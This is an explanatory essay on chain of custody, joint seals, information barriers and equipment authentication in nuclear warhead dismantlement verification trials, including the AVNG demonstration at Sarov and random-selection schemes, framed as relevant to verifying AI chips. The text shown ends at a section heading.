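# Chain of custody and joint sealing in warhead dismantlement verification trials, and their use for AI chips

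## What dismantlement inspectors must establish, and who has practised it

Warhead dismantlement verification means checking that a state has taken apart the nuclear warheads it promised to take apart. So far states have mostly studied and rehearsed it. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only indirectly, through accounting rules, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*. The last of those treaties has expired. Research on verifying warheads goes back to 1967, and much of it concerns custody, which involves keeping track of the object and stopping anyone from tampering with the instruments that measure it. Proposals for verifying how states use AI chips face the same tampering problem, because they would also place measuring devices in buildings that the other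 side controls.

In a dismantlement inspection, the host is the state whose warheads and facilities are under inspection, and the inspector is the state or body that checks the host's declaration. In a June 2009 exercise, for example, Norway played the host, a fictional nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played the inspector, a fictional non-nuclear state called Luvania.

Margaret Beckett, then British foreign secretary, said in a 2007 speech that an inspector has to confirm that the object presented as a warhead is one, that the items that come out of dismantlement came from that object, and that they do not go back into new warheads. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British research programme, quotes the speech.

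Dismantlement is hard to verify because an outsider would see little of the process. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes the American procedure. A retired warhead travels to the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers remove the casing, the fins or parachute, and the firing electronics. They then lift out the "physics package", which holds the nuclear material and the high explosive. In a special cell they separate the explosive from the pit, the fissile core, and the warhead then ceases to exist for accounting purposes. The job takes between five days and three weeks. The pit goes into storage in a sealed steel container, and the plant burns the explosive.

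Under the British concept, the inspector may enter the cell before and after this work, but not during it. One closed container goes in and several come out. Following every component would be unrealistic, so the British programme concentrated on monitoring what enters and leaves the cell. The cell has few entrances, each with a radiation monitor, and every container that passes through them carries a tag.

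### Why the inspectors may not look

One reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states to help any other state make a nuclear weapon, and Article II forbids the other states to seek or accept such help. Many governments take this to mean that nobody may pass on design information learned during an inspection. Britain and some others read it more strictly, according to Anderson and colleagues, and hold that inspectors must not learn such information in the first place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear material, accepted that the prohibition applied to its own multinational staff.

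The other reason is secrecy, which would still apply if both parties had nuclear weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British programme assumed that no inspector of any nationality should learn how a weapon works. It considered giving "privileged inspectors" access to classified information but rejected the idea on national security grounds.

This secrecy makes inspectors less accurate, as a US government experiment showed in 1967. Field Test 34 took place at four of the government's own weapons plants and used 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. Inspectors with the least access judged fewer than half of the weapons correctly, while those with the most access judged about 80 per cent correctly. In separate trials, the organisers tried to cheat on 80 measurements of plutonium and uranium, and the inspectors caught at most three of the attempts. The test's final report still considered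 this chance of detection a substantial risk for a cheat, but it concluded that high certainty required high access. However, Cliff and colleagues note that the number of classified items exposed rose exponentially with access.

The British programme aimed to avoid that trade-off by achieving high confidence without releasing any secrets. Its staff believed technology had improved enough for them to detect evasion much better than the inspectors of 1967 could. They may well be right, but they had not yet discussed this work in public when Anderson and colleagues reviewed the programme.

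### Custody of the item and custody of the equipment

The treaty-accountable item is the object that an agreement requires the host to account for. In the 2009 exercise, it was the pit of a fictional bomb called "Odin". Torland let the inspectors near it only under managed access, which is entry to a sensitive place under agreed limits. For instance, visitors gave up their phones and watches and wrote on numbered note pads that the host collected and read at the exit.

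Chain of custody is the unbroken record of where an object was, what state it was in and who could reach it. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2004), a working paper for a treaty meeting, describes a record card used in British practice that travels with the warhead and that each custodian signs on handing it over. The card serves the owner well, but a foreign inspector has less reason to rely on it because every signature belongs to the host's own staff. The working paper also warns against assuming that Britain's existing systems would satisfy a treaty, since Britain did not install them for that purpose.

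The inspector needs continuity of knowledge, which means having unbroken grounds of their own for believing that the object is the same one and has not been altered. An inspector who seals a storeroom in the evening keeps that continuity if the seals match their photographs the next morning, but loses it if a seal is torn, even if nobody touched the pit stored inside.

Inspectors maintain chain of custody mainly with tags and seals. A tag identifies one object and is hard to copy. A seal shows whether someone has opened something but does not stop them. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how the 2009 exercise combined the two. The host supplied commercial seals for the containers, and the inspectors tagged each one with glitter scattered at random in adhesive, then photographed the pattern. Without the glitter, the host could have replaced a broken seal with an identical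 new one.

The instruments need custody as well as the item, because inspectors cannot see the measurements behind the results. An information barrier is the combination of hardware, software and procedures that turns a secret measurement into a yes-or-no result. The British–Norwegian one recorded gamma rays from a closed container, compared their energies with those of the declared material, showed a green or a red light, and deleted the data. Inspectors therefore cannot use the measurement to check whether a green light is genuine or rigged.

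Each side therefore checks the equipment for a different fault:

- Certification is the host's check that the equipment cannot leak secrets or endanger the facility. Searching a detector for a hidden transmitter would be an example.
- Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment works as agreed and reports truthfully. The British–Norwegian barrier consisted of modules, so that the inspector could ask the host to replace one and then examine the module that came out.

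(British papers also speak of "authenticating" a warhead, which means checking that it is genuine. Below, the word refers to equipment only.)

Neither check proves much about a device once it has spent a night in the other party's hands. The usual solution is a joint seal, which is one seal or a pair that neither side can remove and replace without the other being able to tell. For example, each party could put its own seal on a closed cabinet. For stored reference measurements, a 1997 US Department of Energy study called for a stronger safeguard, a dual lock that neither side could open alone.

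The trials tested custody of the containers much more thoroughly than custody of the equipment. In 2009 the teams swept rooms for radiation, applied seals and compared photographs of glitter. For the equipment, Norway and the United Kingdom say that authentication, certification and chain of custody "were only played notionally", meaning that everyone acted as if these steps had already been done. The host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors reported high confidence at the end, which was justified for the movement of the containers. But their confidence in the green lights depended on assuming that the equipment had been authenticated, certified and kept under chain of custody, which a real inspector could not assume.

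### The initialization problem

Chain of custody can show that an item has not been swapped since custody began, but not that it was a warhead to begin with. Suppose a host builds a dummy containing real plutonium and presents it for dismantlement, while keeping the actual warhead in a bunker. The inspectors seal the dummy's container, follow it through the plant and measure what comes out. Every seal is intact and every check passes, but they have verified the dismantlement of an object that was never a weapon. Better seals would not expose the deception, because the host made no swap while the dummy was in custody.

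The initialization problem is the difficulty of showing that the first object really is a warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom concede that nothing in their exercise could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. They expected that even better information barriers could show only that an object's properties are consistent with a weapon, and could not positively identify it. The host also produced papers with serial numbers and dates, but the host's own papers add little unless a measurement supports them.

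One proposed way around this is to begin custody earlier. The 1997 American study suggested starting at the deployment or storage site. A host that wanted to pass off a dummy would then have to keep it among its working weapons.

Inspectors can also compare radiation signatures. The United Kingdom reported in 2004 that its scientists had measured three pits, and that the two of the same type matched while the third, of another type, differed. A match is good evidence that two objects are of the same type, but it does not show whether the reference object is genuine. In the American study, the inspector would have chosen reference objects from a group that the host declared to be of one type. This guards against a host that fakes a few of the objects, but not against one that fakes the whole group.

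Even a measurement that records the full gamma-ray spectrum may leave doubt about whether an object is a warhead. In 1989 American scientists placed a detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, ran it for some 20 minutes and kept the full spectrum, which showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Anderson and colleagues note that some people have nonetheless suggested the object was not a warhead.

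The British programme used a lower standard. It tested only whether a container held enough fissile material, in pure enough form, to make it probable that some kind of nuclear weapon was inside. That might be tolerable for a treaty that removes a few hundred warheads from thousands, but it looks much weaker as arsenals approach zero, when one hidden warhead matters more.

### The four programmes and where they stand in 2026

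Four international programmes have done most of the work on these problems.

| Programme | Members | Years | What stood in for the warhead | Custody of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative | United States, Russia, IAEA | 1996–2002 | Nothing: its subject was fissile material from weapons | Designed; authentication unresolved at the end |
| UK–Norway Initiative | United Kingdom, Norway | 2007–2015 | A cobalt-60 source in a mock bomb | Acted notionally in 2009 |
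| Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership | United Kingdom, United States, Norway, Sweden | 2015–2019 | A simulated weapon | See LETTERPRESS, below |
| International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification | 30 countries and the European Union (as of 2024) | Launched December 2014 | A simulated weapon | See the exercises of 2019 and 2022, below |

The Trilateral Initiative closed in September 2002 after nearly 200 meetings, with a prototype system for measuring plutonium behind an information barrier. Both governments called it a success, but Mayhew and colleagues say it lost political momentum while questions about how to authenticate equipment and what would count as irreversible were still open. The UK–Norway Initiative and the Quad have also ended.

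The International Partnership may well be continuing, since Mayhew and colleagues give only a launch date for it but end dates for the other three programmes. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched it, and the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024) dates its third phase to 2020–2025. China and Russia attended the first phase as observers but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

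Who took part affects how much the results show. Only the Trilateral Initiative had rival nuclear powers as full partners, and it was also the only one that dealt with material after it had left the warhead. The UK–Norway Initiative and the Quad brought together friendly governments, and the inspectors of 2009 called their host's cooperation "exemplary". An exercise between friendly governments can show whether a procedure is workable, but it is much weaker evidence of how the procedure would hold up against a host that had spent years preparing to defeat it.

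The next official step is a United Nations group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification, which should begin work in 2027. *Exploring verification pathways* (2026), a notice from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announces that a separate expert panel is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026.

There is no well-documented case of a state dismantling a real warhead in front of foreign inspectors. Field Test 34 used real weapons, but it was a domestic American test. Foreign scientists took a measurement aboard the *Slava*, but they did not observe a dismantlement. South Africa gave up its weapons voluntarily, and the IAEA's job was to reconstruct the programme's history afterwards.

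The most likely exception is the tactical warheads that Russia removed from Ukraine in the early 1990s. Interfax's *Russia, Ukraine negotiate implementation of nuclear ammunition disposal agreements*, a Russian news agency report, states that monitoring of their dismantlement took place at facilities of Russia's atomic energy ministry and ended in 2001. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building and let nobody inside. Skipalskiy had opposed the transfer and does not claim to have been one of the observers, so his account is not conclusive. The two accounts are compatible, because observers could have spent years at the facilities without entering the rooms where warheads were dismantled, and the Interfax report does not say that any of them did enter.

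## The Trilateral Initiative's measuring system and how outsiders were to trust it

The Trilateral Initiative began when the Russian atomic energy minister, the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA met in Vienna on 17 September 1996. Nicholas (2023) traces it to commitments by Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. Both countries held plutonium and uranium that they no longer needed for weapons, and the IAEA was to confirm that this material was never used in weapons again.

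Much of the material still had the secret shape and mass of weapon parts. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative from start to finish, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered accepting only material with no secrets left in it, and also considered following warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. They chose an option between these extremes, in which the IAEA would accept plutonium in secret forms but would not try to establish that a given item was a warhead part. This meant they did not have to solve the initialization problem. A container that passed inspection would count as holding at least a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium, wherever the plutonium had come from.

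Shea's *Potential roles for the IAEA* lists three extra tests for plutonium that could have narrowed the gap. Americium would show that nobody had processed the plutonium for some years, so it was not newly made. A lack of oxygen would show that it was metal. Beryllium or another light element would suggest a weapon component. The Initiative adopted none of these tests and never developed a method for uranium.

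### Why the IAEA's usual checks would not work

At a civil nuclear plant, IAEA inspectors read the full output of their instruments, take samples, and test the instruments on reference material they have verified themselves. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) explain in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that the best reference material comes from the stock under inspection. Inspectors cannot use secret items this way, because verifying them would reveal the secret. They would have to test the instruments on unclassified plutonium that might be quite unlike anything in the store.

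The working group first looked for a measurement that would reveal no secrets and found none, so it put ordinary safeguards detectors behind an information barrier.

The state under inspection would build the measuring machine on its own territory, and its security officials would certify it. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, call the resulting danger a "hidden switch", a covert feature that makes the machine pass an item it should fail. Functional tests can show that a machine is broken or badly designed, but they may not expose a hidden switch, because a state that had installed one would leave it off during the tests.

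Having the IAEA supply the machine would only have reversed the problem. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible*, American or Russian officials would have examined the equipment using undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have had to satisfy itself that they had not altered it. If the officials disliked what they found, they might have refused to explain why, or even to return the equipment.

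The working group leaned towards having the host build several identical copies of the equipment, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and keep the others under seal. It also agreed that all three parties should share in the equipment's design, manufacture, testing and continuing authentication. They were still debating how to do this when the Initiative ended.

### Inside the measuring system

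The machine's name was AVNG: AV for "attribute verification", N for neutrons and G for gamma rays. An operator places a closed container in a chamber surrounded by detectors, and the machine answers three questions with green or red lights:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1? Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, while plutonium from power reactors contains much more plutonium-240.
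- Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum? In 2001 the experts had not set this figure and expected it to vary between stocks. The machine that Russia eventually built used 2 kilograms.

A germanium detector provides the first two answers by recording the energy of each gamma ray that strikes it. The pattern of energies shows which isotopes are present and in what proportions.

Finding the mass also takes a neutron counter. Plutonium-240 and the other even-numbered isotopes split spontaneously and give off neutrons in bursts. The counter registers how often two or three neutrons arrive almost together, and comparing the pairs with the triples allows a correction for neutrons from other reactions. Dividing the resulting mass of plutonium-240 by its share of the plutonium, taken from the gamma-ray result, gives the total. For example, one of the test sources described below held 1,000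 grams of plutonium, 6.6 per cent of it plutonium-240. Leaving aside the small contribution of other isotopes, the counter should find about 66 grams, and 66 divided by 0.066 is 1,000, so the mass light should be red.

Shea explains that secrecy rules out investigating why a container failed a test, so the inspectors would reject the container and it would leave the facility. They would not know whether the detector was faulty or someone had attempted fraud.

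Several features protect the host's secrets. Shielded cabinets stop radio signals from getting out. The computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. Their programs are stored on chips that nobody can rewrite. If someone opens the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data. The power stays off until someone takes the system out of its secure state and a waiting period has passed.

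Some of the same features serve the inspector. The shielding also keeps signals out, so an accomplice in the next room could not trigger a hidden switch by radio. The cabinets have the IAEA's usual tamper-indicating features. Operators can do little more than press simple buttons, and the software has as few functions as possible, which leaves less to examine. The machine must complete a calibration, a background reading and a check of the neutron counter before anyone can measure an item.

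The inspector's confidence depended most on the machine's two modes. In open mode, a screen showed the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values. The inspector could put in unclassified plutonium of known composition and check whether the results were correct. In secure mode, the operators had to remove the screen, leaving only the lights.

A good result in open mode is evidence about secure mode only if the machine works the same way in both. A car whose software cleaned up the exhaust only during emissions tests would pass every test. To prevent something similar, the Russian builders used two computers. The control computer reads the door switches and the sensors that detect the type of container, so it can determine which mode is allowed. The measuring computer processes the detector data. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) describes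 the link between them as strictly one-way, from the measuring computer to the control computer. The measuring computer therefore gets no signal about whether the item is secret, and it performs the same operations on everything.

This is probably the best idea in the design, but it does not prevent all cheating. The measuring computer still receives the detector data, and a hidden program could use an odd pattern in the radiation as its cue. The host might, for instance, attach a small extra source to any container it wanted to pass. The inspector also has to confirm that the link is one-way in the installed machine as well as in the drawings. Both problems require examining the hardware and the software.

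### Faults that appeared only in secure mode

Before Russia built its machine, American laboratories built two prototypes. They showed the first at an Initiative workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. The second followed a year later, outside the Initiative, and measured six attributes instead of three.

Both prototypes developed intermittent problems in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers had diagnostic information only in open mode, when the machines were working properly. Langner and colleagues, some of whom worked on the prototypes, report that finding the causes took a great deal of time.

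This was only a nuisance for the engineers, who had built the prototypes and could take them apart. It would have been much more serious for an inspector, because a hidden switch would also make the machine behave differently once the screen was gone. An inspector who could see only a few lights would have had no way to tell a loose connection from a deception.

Langner and colleagues suggested showing the machine's error codes on a display that only the host could see, which would make repairs easier. The codes would pass through a barrier that let information out of the machine but not in, so the host could not use the display to interfere with the measurement. However, the inspector would have to trust the host's account of the codes.

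American laboratories were also working on a more useful tool for the inspector, an electronic pulse generator that imitates the output of a radiation detector. The inspector could use it to test the measuring system across a wide range of cases without relying on plutonium from the host.

### The demonstration at Sarov

The Initiative ended in 2002, but American and Russian weapons laboratories continued the work under a contract between them. VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, assembled the complete AVNG in 2009 and demonstrated it over three days that June. The American observers played roughly the role that IAEA inspectors would have played.

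The observers sat in a conference room in an open part of the site, linked by telephone to the secure area where the machine stood. In the mornings, Russian operators ran the tests while a video camera recorded continuously. In the afternoons, the observers watched the recording and asked Russian experts questions.

The observers therefore needed reason to believe that the film was genuine. Each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's film. They telephoned requests, such as to smile and wave at the camera, and compared the times in their notes with the recording. The operators also brought them printouts from the open-mode screen to check against the picture.

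The test plutonium had its own chain of custody. The Mayak plant made four sources, which were certified as Russian state reference materials. A separate Russian organization, the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering, measured them with gamma-ray, neutron and heat instruments, and American specialists confirmed from the data that the sources matched their certificates. The sources were then sealed in storage containers and shipped to Sarov, where the seals were checked before the measurements. Without that check, the machine could have given the expected answer about the wrong object. The check took place in the secure area, so the observers depended on the film for this as well.

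*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, gives a day-by-day account of the demonstration. The table lists the test items and the lights each was expected to produce.

| Test item | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio | Correct lights: plutonium, ratio, mass | Measurements listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg plutonium | 0.07 | Green, green, red | Days 1 and 2, open mode |
| 3.5 kg plutonium | 0.07 | Green, green, green | Day 1, open mode |
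| 1 kg plutonium | 0.25 | Green, red, red | Days 2 and 3, open mode; day 3, secure mode |
| 2 kg plutonium | 0.10 | On both thresholds | None |
| Imitator (californium and europium) | No plutonium | First light red | Day 2, open mode |

Every measurement gave the right pattern of lights. The observers once chose which source would go in next. They also asked for a calibration using the empty container instead of the one holding the calibration sources, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

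The most informative test came on the third day. A groove in the container marked its contents as unclassified. After measuring the source with the 0.25 ratio in open mode, the operators filled in the groove so that the machine would treat the same plutonium as secret. They removed the screen, closed the doors, armed the alarms and measured it again. The source failed two of the three tests, as it should have. The machine had evidently not been rigged in the crudest way, to show green whenever the screen was removed.

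The operators then opened a door in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a run, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the circuit breaker. In each case the system shut down as designed.

All this is good evidence that the detectors and software worked, and that a Russian weapons laboratory could build such a machine and get it certified as able to protect secrets. Certification had been half of the problem, and Sarov largely solved it for this machine.

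The evidence on authentication is weaker. Kondratov and colleagues list only one measurement in secure mode. The faults in the American prototypes were intermittent, so one good run is little evidence that the Russian machine was free of similar ones. No item that should have passed all three tests was measured in secure mode, nor was any real weapon part. The listed measurements do not include the 2-kilogram source, which would have shown how the machine handled a borderline case.

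From the baggage tag and the waving, the observers could tell when the camera was running, but not what was inside the cabinet. For that they relied mainly on their own history with the project. Americans had helped to write the specifications, followed the construction and seen the test results, so they recognised the components. An IAEA inspector who arrived later would have had none of this background. Thron and colleagues write that authenticating such a system will generally not produce absolute confidence, and they offer many partial measures instead. They mention that the modular electronics could allow observers to pick components at random for examination, but only as a possibility.

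Mayhew points out that the IAEA would still have to authenticate the machine itself before using it.

### Watching the store

A measurement would show what a container held on arrival, but the IAEA also had to be sure for years afterwards that nobody had emptied or exchanged it. The main Russian site was a new store at Mayak, which was being built with American help to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. The American counterpart was the K-Area store at the Savannah River site.

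Inspectors could not measure everything again at each visit, because the stores were large and fetching a single container took a long time. The working group settled informally on what Shea calls "the 1 percent solution". It chose sample sizes on the assumption that a diversion of about 1 per cent of the stock could signal a strategic change. If 1 per cent of the containers in a very large store are bad, an inspector who measures *n* of them at random misses every bad one with a probability of about 0.99 to the power *n*. Reducing that probability below 5 per cent still takes about 300 measurements. One per cent of 50 tons is also half a ton of plutonium, enough for dozens of warheads.

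Continuous monitoring was meant to limit repeat measurements. *Trilateral Initiative Inventory Monitoring Systems*, by Mangan, Matter and colleagues, describes a scheme of nested layers. Each layer covers the whole stock and is divided into segments, which are smaller in the inner layers. In one possible arrangement, cameras would cover the hall, sensors would cover each row, and a device on each container would detect movement. If the cameras failed one night, the row sensors would still have a record. If one row's sensor had failed too, inspectors could use the devices on that row's containers. They would have to remeasure a container only if every layer protecting it had failed. The designers wanted such failures to require no more measurements than the random sample the IAEA would take anyway.

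Langner and colleagues describe a simple radiation gauge that might have been part of such a system. A gauge at each storage position would show that the container was still there. In 2001 they had tested the idea in computer simulations.

The monitoring equipment posed the same trust problem as the AVNG. Under *General Technical Requirements (GTR) for Inventory Monitoring Systems (IMS)* (Pshakin, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2001), the host would design and build the system and the IAEA would approve it. Each sensor had to add authentication information to its data before sending them. If a sensor could not do this, the line from it needed tamper-indicating protection up to the point where other equipment could add the information. The system also had to pass an independent vulnerability assessment that the IAEA had approved. Inspectors would review the data at the store and take away only what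 the host had agreed to release.

None of this was implemented. In 2001, Pshakin and colleagues listed even preliminary designs for Mayak and K-Area as possible future work. Shea wrote in 2008 that the parties had essentially agreed on verification arrangements for both stores. Both accounts can be true, because governments can agree on who may do what in a building before anyone designs the sensors.

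The plan did include a later check that would have been much harder to fool. The plutonium would eventually go to a conversion plant, where workers would remove its secret properties so that it could become reactor fuel. The IAEA would rely on the red and green lights for containers entering the plant, but it would take ordinary quantitative measurements of everything that came out. If a host had got containers with too little plutonium past the AVNG, these measurements might reveal the shortfall. The drawback was the delay, since Shea estimated that disposing of the 68 tonnes covered by a parallel American–Russian agreement would probably take 25 years or more.

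### The agreement that never came into force

The legal side of the Initiative was a model verification agreement, a template for treaties between the IAEA and each state. The existing arrangements were voluntary. In 1993, for example, the United States placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards but could have withdrawn them at will.

Under the model agreement, each state would choose what material to submit and when. After that, it would have to accept inspections and could not take the material back for military use. Monitoring would end only under set conditions, such as when the material had been used up, diluted beyond any nuclear use, or placed under another IAEA inspection regime.

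According to Shea, Russia and the United States were very close to accepting this text by November 2001, but they had not agreed on what made disposal irreversible. The United States planned to submit whole pits, while Russia planned to recast its pits as solid balls first, which would remove some secrets but not others. It was unclear whether either side would accept the other's terms. They also had not settled who would pay. Mayhew gives one unofficial estimate of $10 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the stores and the conversion plants.

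Politics seems to have mattered more than any of these. The parallel agreement on plutonium disposal, signed in 2000, had already drawn attention away from the Initiative. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had adopted that year, which included the Initiative. Putin's government was less enthusiastic than Yeltsin's had been. Shea (2014) recalls in a conference talk, *The Trilateral Initiative*, that the new administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". They could do so easily because the Initiative was formally a feasibility study and created no obligations.

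The working group's final report in 2002 said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out verification. That is hard to reconcile with the unfinished debate about authentication, unless the group saw authentication as a procedural issue that could be resolved with more time. Mayhew takes roughly that view and thinks the parties could probably have resolved it. That view may be right, but the Sarov demonstration seven years later did not settle the question, because the IAEA had yet to do its own authentication.

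When the two governments closed the Initiative, they announced that their experts would promptly begin talks on further three-way cooperation. Mayhew reports that no such meeting had taken place as of 2021.

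## Preparing equipment when both sides want the last inspection

The Trilateral Initiative ended without settling how an inspector could authenticate a machine that the host had already certified. Part of the difficulty is that each side wants the last private inspection, because whoever has it could alter the machine. Suppose the host certifies a detector and the inspector then takes it away to authenticate it. The host can no longer be sure that the detector contains no transmitter, so it wants to inspect it again. If it does so in private, the inspector can no longer be sure that the detector contains no hidden switch.

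In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) trace the conflict to two traditions. In most IAEA inspections of civil plants, the inspector designs and builds the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. In some American work on warhead measurements, the host built the equipment and the inspector got an often very limited chance to authenticate it. Neither suits a treaty in which either side can refuse the equipment.

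The inspector cannot wait until after the measurement to take apart the machine that measured the warhead. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, assumes that equipment which has recorded classified information will never leave the host country and that the inspector will never get to analyse it.

Without authentication, the measurement would be nearly worthless. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001), written for the American side of the Mayak project, points out that an inspector who has to trust the host about the machine could just as well trust the host about the container, at much lower cost.

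### What the START treaties allowed

The United States and Russia dealt with a mild form of this conflict under the START treaties. Inspectors brought neutron detectors, mainly to confirm that certain objects, such as cruise missiles declared non-nuclear, gave off no more neutrons than their surroundings.

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, written for the 1991 treaty, required the inspecting country to first hand over a sample of each item except the radioactive calibration source. The host had 30 days to accept or refuse it. The inspecting country could then keep up to three sets of equipment at each point of entry. The host had five days to examine each set on arrival and could partly disassemble it, provided the other side was present and the equipment was not damaged. The inspecting country then checked that the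 set still worked and stored it in its own tamper-proof containers, in a secure room on the host's territory.

An arriving inspection team examined the containers, chose one set and had up to four hours to test it against a small neutron source. The detector's sensitivity had to be within 15 per cent of its laboratory value. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the team could use a set it had brought. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* kept a similar arrangement for storage. The equipment stayed in the host's room under the inspecting country's locks and seals, and nobody could get to it unless both countries were present.

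The inspector had the last check, and the host could accept this because its escorts were watching and the detectors did little more than count neutrons. That simplicity also made the detectors easy to authenticate. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes authentication under New START as mostly checking whether the detector responded to a test source, with little or no checking of the counter's software. A machine that analyses a warhead's plutonium has much more software and handles secret information. Under START, a faulty detector set was sent home for diagnosis, but a machine that had held warhead data could not be.

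### The six steps

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose to give each side the last private inspection, but of different units:

1. Both parties design the system together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. Each keeps an identical "gold copy" for reference.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for use, and one or more others to take away. Any that remain become spares, under joint seal.
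4. The inspector examines the copies it took away at its own site, by any method it likes, including destroying them.
5. Both parties test the chosen copy at the host's facility.
6. They use it to measure the treaty-accountable item.

The host thus gets the last private inspection of the machine that will measure its warhead, while the inspector gets the last one of copies that should be identical to it. Because the host does not know in step 2 which copies will go to the inspector's laboratory, it cannot alter any of them without risking detection.

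Geelhood and colleagues had already recommended random selection and private testing of duplicates in 2001. The later paper ordered these measures so that equipment could stay certified after it was authenticated.

Under joint design, neither party may include a "black box", meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural part of the system that one of them does not fully understand. An inspector could not insist on a sealed chip to authenticate the result, and a host could not insist on an unexplained filter to protect its secrets. In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues also rule out secret keys. The inspector therefore cannot use a common protection against forged data, which is to have the device sign its output with a key that only the inspector controls.

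A more recent American design divides the work differently. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own unit for receiving the result. Because the host does not write the program, it cannot hide a switch there. But the host would still have to search the program for leaks, and the inspector would still have to check whether the host's circuits ran it faithfully.

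### Who holds which copy, and when

The six steps work only if the right party keeps custody of the right unit at each stage. The last row of the table follows from the rule that used equipment stays with the host.

| Interval | Copy for use | Copies for teardown | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification to selection | Host | Host | Host |
| Selection to measurement | Host and inspector | Inspector | Host and inspector |
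| After measurement | Host | Inspector | Host and inspector |

Before the selection, the host needs custody of every copy to protect its certification, but the inspector doesn't need custody of any, because the teardown might reveal an alteration made at this stage. From the moment of selection, the inspector has to watch both the copy that stays behind and the copies on their way to its laboratory. The host no longer needs custody of the copies that leave, provided they never return to service.

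The spares need a joint seal because each side has a reason to tamper with them. Once the inspector has chosen its teardown copies, the host could alter a spare with much less risk of being caught, then arrange for the working copy to break down. The inspector could plant a transmitter in a spare and hope that the working copy fails. If a spare is needed, the inspector should again choose it at random from those that remain.

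### How much random selection proves

A worked example gives an idea of the odds. (It is the author's own calculation and does not come from any of the papers.) The host presents *N* = 10 copies, having secretly altered *t* of them. The inspector uses one and tears down *m* = 3 others. For now, assume that the teardown always recognises an altered copy. The chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and finds nothing wrong in the other three is

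(*t*/*N*) × C(*N* − *t*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The first factor is the chance that the copy in use is an altered one. The second is the chance that all three teardown copies come from the unaltered ones. For two altered copies, this gives 2/10 × 56/84, or 13.3 per cent.

| Altered copies (*t*) | Teardown finds at least one | Altered copy used, none found | The same, if teardown recognises only half of altered copies |
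|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 92% | 6.0% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

If the teardown is perfect, the host does best to alter two copies. It then has a 13.3 per cent chance of success and a 53 per cent chance of leaving physical evidence of cheating in the inspector's laboratory. In the remaining third of cases, both altered copies end up among the six spares and might still be useful to the host later.

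If the host alters only one copy in a batch of ten, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector will use that copy. The other nine are then all clean, so tearing down more of them does not reduce the host's chance of success. Only a larger batch does. The host could also try again with a new batch before each visit. If it altered one copy every time until it either succeeded or got caught, it would succeed first in one case out of four.

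Whether such odds would deter a government depends on how much exposure would harm it. Success would be valuable, because one altered machine could pass every dummy presented during the visit, and the inspector could never examine that machine afterwards. But a government would have to want this badly to accept a 30 or 53 per cent chance of handing the inspector proof of the tampering.

Larger batches cost more, and ten copies of a machine the size of the AVNG would be very expensive. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, suggest selecting modules instead of whole systems. They show a neutron detector made of six separate polyethylene slabs, and an inspector could take one slab home far more easily than the whole detector. They consider size more important than complexity, because a laboratory with enough time can analyze a complicated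 item if someone can get it there. But modules can be too small, since small items are easier to lose track of during the selection.

### How a host could beat the odds

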